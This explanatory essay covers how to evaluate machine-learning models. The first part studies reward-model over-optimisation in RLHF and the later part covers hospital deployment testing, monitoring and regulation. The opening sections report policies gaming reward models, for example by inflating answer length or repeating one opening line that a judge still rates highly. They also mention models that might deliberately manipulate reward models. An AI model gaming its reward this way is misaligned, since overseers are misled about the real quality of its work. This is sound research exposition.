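Reliance on answer length is the best-documented flaw of this kind. If the longer answer in a training pair is usually the better one, a reward model can learn to score answers partly by length. Like the markings on the COVID-19 X-rays, length remains a useful cue on held-out pairs from the same source.

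Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of questions and human ratings, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Each win rate below is the share of comparisons in which language-model judges chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. The last four rows compare the ordinary reward model with one trained to rely less on length.

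| | WebGPT | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, ordinary reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Accuracy, ordinary | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation with length, ordinary | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy, modified | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Correlation with length, modified | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

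The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models. The judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model had a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on conversations. Some of the extra length may also have been useful, since longer answers can be more informative.

The ordinary and modified reward models had almost the same accuracy on WebGPT, 61.5% and 62.5%, so a developer comparing those figures would not have seen that one model depended on length far more than the other. When the researchers instead balanced the training pairs by length, accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%, so the ordinary model had probably learned little there apart from length.

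*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a similarly strong link between an answer's length and its score across 4,000 answers, using a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Accuracy would be a good guide if a reward model's errors were only random noise. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) give formulas for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Under these assumptions, an accuracy of 0.82 implies that about 71% of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality, so more optimisation would never make the answers worse.

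Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. The rank correlation between a substitute's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

More accurate reward models therefore tended to produce better policies, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. With one gold model, true quality hardly fell as optimisation increased, as the noise formula predicts. With another, true quality fell for nearly every substitute, which suggests systematic flaws like the one in the example above.

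For PPO, accuracy was most informative on test pairs that compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because training moves the policy towards the top of the quality range. Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations only slightly, from about 0.64 to at most 0.69.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies. The researchers trained small language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness that were 44% to 77% accurate. But they used a single dataset and judged the policies with other reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate. This is weak evidence that more accurate reward models produce worse policies, since a policy could lose points for answers that people would have preferred.

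There is a clearer reason why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the distances between them. A reward model may rank every answer correctly but give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The policy then has little to gain from any change, and it learns slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

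(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where reward variance measures how widely the scores of the policy's own answers spread. Cutting the variance to an eighth at least doubles this lower limit on training time.

The experiment used a model with 2.8 billion parameters, after all the reward models had been put on the same scale. The table shows four of the reward models, including one made by squeezing the gold model's scores closer together without changing their order.

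| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's answers | Accuracy, existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Trained on a half-and-half mix | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Trained on the existing dataset | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, but at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the existing dataset. The two negative correlations are partly due to the artificial model in the last row, so they don't mean that accuracy is usually harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

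Accuracy matters more as training continues. Razin and colleagues found that true quality levelled off sooner with imperfect reward models and could then fall. In best-of-n sampling, the distances between scores make no difference, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Developers often pick a reward model from a public ranking. RewardBench, the first widely used ranking, became less helpful as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training.

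*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three others, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The topics include factual errors, mathematics, safety and precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on RewardBench.

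The new scores predict best-of-n results well. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on other tests when each reward model picked the best of 16 answers.

Benchmark scores were much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low-scoring reward models did worse, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 mostly brought the policy to around 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they came from a different line of models than the policy. The researchers consider accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training. They advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe to train their own from their policy's line of models, instead of downloading the finished one.

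### Judges that reason before they answer

Some newer reward models are language models that compare two answers and write a verdict. Writing out their reasoning first tends to make them more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether reasoning first also makes them better for training, using creative writing. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for stories on Reddit, supplied the labels for smaller judges.

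At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge on held-out pairs more often than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% at an intermediate stage of its training to 82.3% later, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

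Larger judges did help. The best judge for a 4-billion-parameter policy was the largest verdict-only one, with 14 billion parameters.

These results don't show that reasoning is bad for a judge, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have shared quirks with the winning side. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the verdict-only side's story in 42, about what would be expected by chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the verdict-only judge began with the same line. Human readers would have noticed this quickly, but the gold judge still rated the policy highly.

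### How far the 2022 curves still hold

The general pattern has held up well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling and methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As they increased the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain in true quality grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). If the gain were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

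Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with log M. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the results, although plain log M did about as well for the smallest reward model. The researchers selected and reweighted existing answers and did not train any policies, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and found that the larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a later result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion one when trained directly on preferences. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with a reasoning judge, however, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and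 the 4-billion one after about 320. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues' finding, because Raychev and colleagues measured training steps instead of KL divergence. Still, a developer can't assume that a stopping point found on a small policy will suit a larger one.

Updating the reward model with fresh human preferences during training can delay the decline. Under simplifying assumptions, the 2022 formula implies that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final quality. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from eight to sixteen.

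Most of these experiments replace human raters with a model, so they leave out how people can be fooled. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their policies to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they warned that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

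## What a fuller evaluation measures before deployment

In most of the reward-model experiments, another model stood in for human raters because people cost too much. Developers who test a model before deployment are also tempted to leave people out, since labelled cases are easy to reuse and trials with people are slow. It makes sense to test on labelled cases first and to involve real users only if the model passes.

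Researchers usually evaluate a model to learn whether a training method works, but a hospital needs to know what one particular model will do among its own staff and patients. Hutchinson and colleagues reviewed 200 papers and found that published evaluations mostly test the training method.

Model B from the opening example has an accuracy of 0.82. It flags 160 of 200 ill patients and 140 of 800 healthy ones. A hospital wants to use it to decide who gets a confirming test, and considers a missed illness ten times as bad as a needless test. The table lists the steps of an evaluation in order. The limits in it are examples, and the hospital should set its own before it sees any results, because it is easy to relax a limit that a promising model has just missed.

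| Step | Statistic | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| State the use and the cost of errors | Flags per week, and the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Nobody can say what staff will do about a flag |
| Compare with simple rules and current practice | Weighted cost of errors per 1,000 patients | No clear saving over current practice |
| Choose the threshold | Sensitivity and flags per 1,000 patients | No threshold gives a sensitivity of 0.75 with 350 flags or fewer |
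| Report subgroups | Sensitivity and specificity, with 95% intervals | The interval for any group's sensitivity extends below 0.70 |
| Measure calibration | Actual illness rate among patients near the threshold | The rate is more than twice the stated risk |
| Test at outside sites | The same figures at the same threshold | Sensitivity below 0.70 at any site |
| Run stress tests | Share of predictions that change | More than 2% change when only an irrelevant detail does |
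| Test unfamiliar inputs | Share of unsuitable records the model declines | Less than 90% |
| Run it silently, then with users | Cases found before staff act, then results with and without the model | Staff with the model do no better than staff without it |
| Monitor it | PPV, and illness in a sample of unflagged patients | No plan for checking unflagged patients, or nobody with authority to switch the model off |

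### Costs, baselines and the threshold

Suppose nurses at the hospital already use a paper checklist. It catches 140 of the 200 ill patients and wrongly flags 80 of the healthy ones.

| Rule | Accuracy | Missed | False alarms | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.86 | 60 | 80 | 680 |
| Model B | 0.82 | 40 | 140 | 540 |
| Flag everyone | 0.20 | 0 | 800 | 800 |

The checklist is more accurate, but model B leads to less harm. The 140-unit reduction in harm is uncertain. If model B flags 30 ill patients and 100 healthy ones that the checklist does not, and the checklist flags 10 ill patients and 40 healthy ones that model B does not, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 14 to 266. With 800 patients instead of 1,000, in the same proportions, the interval would reach zero.

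The costs also determine the threshold. If a patient's risk of illness is p, leaving the patient unflagged costs 10 × p on average, and flagging costs 1 − p. The hospital should flag the patient when

10 × p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11 ≈ 0.09

The hospital should confirm this threshold on cases kept apart from the final test.

When one kind of error is intolerable, an evaluator can cap its rate instead of weighing it against other errors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) does this in comparing four detectors of AI-written text, where a false positive can mean accusing an honest student of cheating. With false positives capped at 0.5%, only Pangram still detected AI text accurately. Even under that cap, a detector could wrongly flag up to 50 of every 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves.

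### Enough cases in every subgroup

Subgroup results need far more cases than most test sets contain. To estimate a sensitivity of about 0.80 to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs

1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² ≈ 246

positive cases in each subgroup. Healthy patients don't count towards this number. The next table shows how many patients a group must contain to supply enough positive cases.

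| Margin of error | Positive cases | Patients, base rate 20% | Patients, base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 310 | 1,240 |
| 5 points | 246 | 1,230 | 4,920 |
| 3 points | 683 | 3,415 | 13,660 |
| 2 points | 1,537 | 7,685 | 30,740 |

If a group makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients, a random sample would need about 12,300 people to include 1,230 from that group. Model B's test set of 1,000 would include only about 20 ill patients from the group, which gives a margin of error of roughly 18 points. The hospital can save effort by collecting extra cases from small groups. Measuring the gap between two groups to within 5 points takes twice as many ill patients from each group, about 492.

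Testing many groups also produces false warnings. If the evaluator checks ten groups, there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one 95% interval misses the true value. If the model narrowly fails for one group, a second test on new cases is therefore worth running, as long as the hospital doesn't deploy the model in the meantime.

### What worst-group accuracy costs

Many researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. The groups usually combine a trait with a label, such as women who are ill. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called SubpopBench to study this measure. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays.

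Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and then choose one. Yang and colleagues compared rules for choosing when the patients' groups are unrecorded. The table shows how much worst-group accuracy each rule lost, averaged over six datasets, compared with always picking the version that was best for the worst group.

| Version the developer keeps | Points lost |
|---|---|
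| Highest accuracy on its worst class | 1.8 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 2.7 |
| Highest AUROC | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 |

On one collection of chest X-rays, choosing a model by overall accuracy lowered performance by 31 points. The best selection rule needs only the labels. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it takes the lower of each model's sensitivity and specificity, then keeps the model for which that figure is highest. Models A and B both have an accuracy of 0.82, but the rule picks B because its lower figure is 0.80, while A's is 0.20.

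On representative datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision (also called PPV) on their worst class. Part of this is probably the ordinary trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose that 5% of patients are ill, and a developer lowers the threshold so that sensitivity rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.80. Accuracy for the worst-served class rises from 0.50 to 0.80, but PPV falls from 0.34 to 0.17. A hospital that sets a minimum worst-group accuracy therefore needs a minimum PPV as well.

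Retraining can't improve a model's performance on every group it serves poorly. Retraining methods helped when the training data contained a shortcut or too few examples of one label. None of the rebalancing strategies helped with groups missing from the training data, so a hospital with such patients needs a model whose developers have collected data on them.

### Calibration and outside sites

Model B's threshold of 0.09 makes sense only if about 9% of the patients given a 9% risk are ill. If 20% of patients near the threshold are ill, the hospital is sending home people it should test by its own weighing of missed illness against unnecessary tests. An average calibration error over all patients can hide this, so the evaluator should also check calibration near the threshold. Measuring a 9% rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 790 patients from that range. Developers can often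 correct poorly calibrated probabilities without retraining the model, but the hospital then has to test the corrected version.

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 500 image classifiers on wildlife photographs, tumour slides and satellite images. Calibration often worsened on data from new places or times. The paper measured robustness as accuracy on shifted data divided by accuracy on the original test. If model B's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.74 at another hospital, its robustness would be 0.90.

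Accuracy on one kind of shifted data was a worse predictor of accuracy on another kind than the original test score was. A good result at one outside hospital is therefore limited evidence about the next, so model B should be tested at several. Corso and colleagues averaged their results over three shifts because they wanted models that did well on all of them. But a hospital group deciding where to install a model should look at each site separately, because good results elsewhere don't help patients at the site where the model does worst.

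Evaluators should also keep the decision threshold fixed when they test a model at a new site, because the model can still have a good AUROC there but miss almost every case at that threshold, as one X-ray model did at Stanford.

### Edited, damaged and unfamiliar records

To check whether model B depends on the referral-clinic code, the hospital can switch the code on or off in existing records and run the model again. If B uses only the code, every prediction changes.

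Someone has to decide beforehand which details should not affect the prediction. A referral from a specialist can be real evidence of illness, so a doctor might accept some change in the score because of it. But the font of a label or the hour a clerk entered the record should make no difference.

Damaged inputs need a separate test, in which the evaluator might, for example, delete a laboratory result, enter it in the wrong units or blur an image, and measure how quickly sensitivity falls. Corso and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks, in which software searches for tiny changes to an image that make the model fail. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which funded their study, considers such attacks less relevant to medical images than to content moderation. But *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh,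 2022) cites attacks that substitute words in medical notes or change reimbursement codes. A clinic that bills by diagnosis could have a financial motive to try them.

A model should also recognise inputs it was not built for. A model for adults might be given a child's record, or a tumour classifier an image of a tumour type missing from its training data. Corso and colleagues tested this by giving wildlife classifiers images of tumours, satellite pictures, cells and random noise. These differ so much from wildlife photographs that a classifier could recognise them as unfamiliar and still fail on harder cases, such as a species of deer it was not trained on.

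The result also depends on how the software detects unfamiliar inputs. Corso and colleagues applied four detection methods to the same models, and the R² between pairs of methods ranged from 0.18 to 0.96. The hospital should therefore test the detector it will install and count the ordinary records it rejects. If 10 of 1,000 records are unsuitable and the detector rejects 9 of them and 5% of the other 990, staff will have to review about 59 records by hand.

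### Trials with staff and with the public

A model that passes these tests can run on live patients with its output hidden from staff, as the sepsis alarm did at some hospitals. But this can't test how staff respond to the output.

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had performed about as well as specialists on stored photographs. In 2020, Beede and colleagues at Google published a study of its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses often took the photographs in poorly lit rooms, and the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, and slow internet connections delayed the results of others. The system was right to decline doubtful cases, but nobody had measured beforehand how many there would be.

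An Oxford-led trial found an even larger gap with chatbots. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

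The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

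The conversations lost information in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct, so participants had to pick out the right one from mostly wrong suggestions. Judging by the figures above, about half or more of the people who saw a relevant condition failed to report one. Two participants described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

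Tests without real participants would not have predicted this. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on matching questions from medical exams than they did with participants, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. The models also did better with simulated participants than with real people, and the simulated results were only weakly related to the real ones.

It was the largest user study of its kind, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). But the participants were acting out someone else's illness, and people in real pain may describe it better or worry about different things. The three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. More medical knowledge alone could hardly have helped participants name conditions, though, because the old models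 already named them in 95% of cases when given the full scenario.

For model B, the equivalent trial would randomly assign some staff to see its flags and others to work without them. All three chatbots would have failed the rule in the table above, because people did no better with them than without.

### Monitoring, and when to switch the model off

Flagged patients get the confirming test, so after deployment the hospital will learn which of them are ill. It can compare the share who are ill with the expected PPV of 0.53. With 300 flags, chance can move that share by nearly 6 percentage points either way, so the hospital might suspend the model if PPV stays below 0.45 for two consecutive periods.

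Missed cases are harder to see because unflagged patients don't get the test. A model could start missing twice as many people while its PPV stayed the same. In the example, 40 of the 700 unflagged patients are ill, or 5.7%. The hospital would have to test a random sample of about 520 unflagged patients to measure that rate to within 2 points, and without such testing it can't know the model's sensitivity in use.

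A hospital should re-evaluate a model after changes such as an update to the model, a new scanner or laboratory, or a different mix of patients, even if no bad results have appeared. Groh recommends replacing fixed benchmarks with a continuing supply of new test cases from a well-specified source. A hospital could do this by adding recent patients' cases to its test set every few months.

### One reliability score or several

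In 2022, Stanford's "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) tested 30 language models on 16 core tasks and, where possible, measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It reported each property separately, so readers could see where a model with high accuracy was weak.

Corso and colleagues instead combined five equally weighted properties into one reliability score: accuracy, robustness to shifted data, robustness to attacks, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. They converted the expected calibration error (ECE) into a score of 1 − ECE/0.5. The models in the next table are invented, and the last always answers "negative" with 80% confidence. We assume that the share of patients who are ill is 20% everywhere.

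| | Model E | Model F | Always negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Robustness to shifted data | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to attacks | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Models E and F have the same average, but at a new hospital E would be right 74% of the time and F only 49%. The rule that never finds anyone ill has a higher average than both. It can't lose accuracy under attack because it ignores its input, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses detail and that the right weights depend on the application. They set no pass marks because acceptable failure rates differ so much. Some aviation systems must fail no more than once in a billion hours, while doctors accept far higher rates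 when the alternative is also risky.

Their results give another reason to keep the measurements separate. For most pairs of properties, the R² was below 0.2, so a good result on one did little to predict the others. The main exception was that models more robust to shifted data also tended to be better calibrated. Before calculating these figures, the researchers subtracted the average for each family of training methods, which removed any tendency for a better method to improve several properties at once. The figures therefore describe models trained in similar ways, and the properties may be more closely related across methods.

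Some methods helped broadly. Combining several models raised the best reliability score by an average of 0.12, while starting from a pretrained model or training on altered copies of the images each added about 0.08. In its summary of the research, CSET emphasises that most changes improved only one measure at a time. CSET also reports that training on altered images did not clearly improve calibration, whereas the paper reports that calibration improved most. Both agree that regulators can't infer one property from another, and CSET concludes that a single test for reliability would be a mistake.

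A combined score can help a developer narrow hundreds of candidates down to a few. Before deploying one, the hospital should set a separate limit for each property and use an average, if at all, only to choose among models that meet every limit. This takes more work, and people will argue over the limits. But an average also depends on a judgement about how much one failure matters compared with another, and equal weights make that judgement harder to notice.

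### The objection that testing never ends

No evaluation can cover every condition that arises in deployment. If ten conditions matter, such as age group, scanner type and time of day, and each has only two values, there are 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination on 246 positive cases would require more than 250,000 ill patients. Groh argues that eliminating the problem would require knowing the whole population's data and how they change over time and place, which is rarely possible outside games and artificial datasets.

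Delaying deployment can also do harm. Model B catches 20 more ill patients per 1,000 than the nurses' checklist. If the hospital sees 10,000 such patients a year and B really works, a year of extra testing means about 200 more missed illnesses.

These are good reasons to match the effort to the stakes, but they don't justify relying on one accuracy figure. The comparison with a simple rule takes minutes, and the referral-code test needs only existing records. If the model fails either one, the hospital can stop before paying for outside data or a trial. It can also limit the model to uses the evidence supports. If the test set contained too few patients under 30, staff can avoid using the model for that group until there are enough to test it on. Groh lists three ways to reduce unexpected errors: stating a model's limitations clearly, using expert judgement about what might change, and continually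 renewing the tests.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act leaves most of these decisions to developers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but sets no minimum. Developers must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this, as the European Commission's *Article 15* explains.

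These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the law, which include some policing and welfare decisions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Providers will still have to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission will issue guidance on monitoring plans, due by September 2027, instead of a binding template.

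The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers report results for subgroups with confidence intervals and describe how they will monitor the device after sale. The agency's guidance documents don't bind manufacturers. Separate guidance from December 2024 explains how a manufacturer can get planned updates to a model authorised in advance.

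TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for researchers who report on models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's future health. Its items include measures of calibration as well as accuracy or AUROC, and results for important subgroups. The checklist covers only reporting, so a model can be poor even if researchers follow every item.

A company can also break consumer law by advertising a misleading accuracy figure. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as more than 98% accurate. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the detector's model had been tuned only on academic writing, although customers used it for marketing text. On non-academic text, its accuracy was about 53%.

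Even that figure is ambiguous. In the legal notice, it is the share of AI-generated text that the model classified correctly. That would make it a sensitivity, which does not measure how often the model wrongly flags human writing. In the FTC's press announcement, it is the accuracy on general-purpose content, which would be barely better than a coin toss if half the texts were human. Jabarian and Imas avoid this ambiguity by reporting separate error rates for human and AI-generated text.

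The commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. The order normally lasts 20 years.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against another AI company, Rytr, under a White House plan that called for a review of all the commission's final orders, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The FTC's case page for Workado lists the final order and no later change. In setting aside the Rytr order, an FTC official objected to condemning a technology because someone might misuse it. The Workado order may be safer because the complaint was about a figure the company had advertised without adequate evidence.
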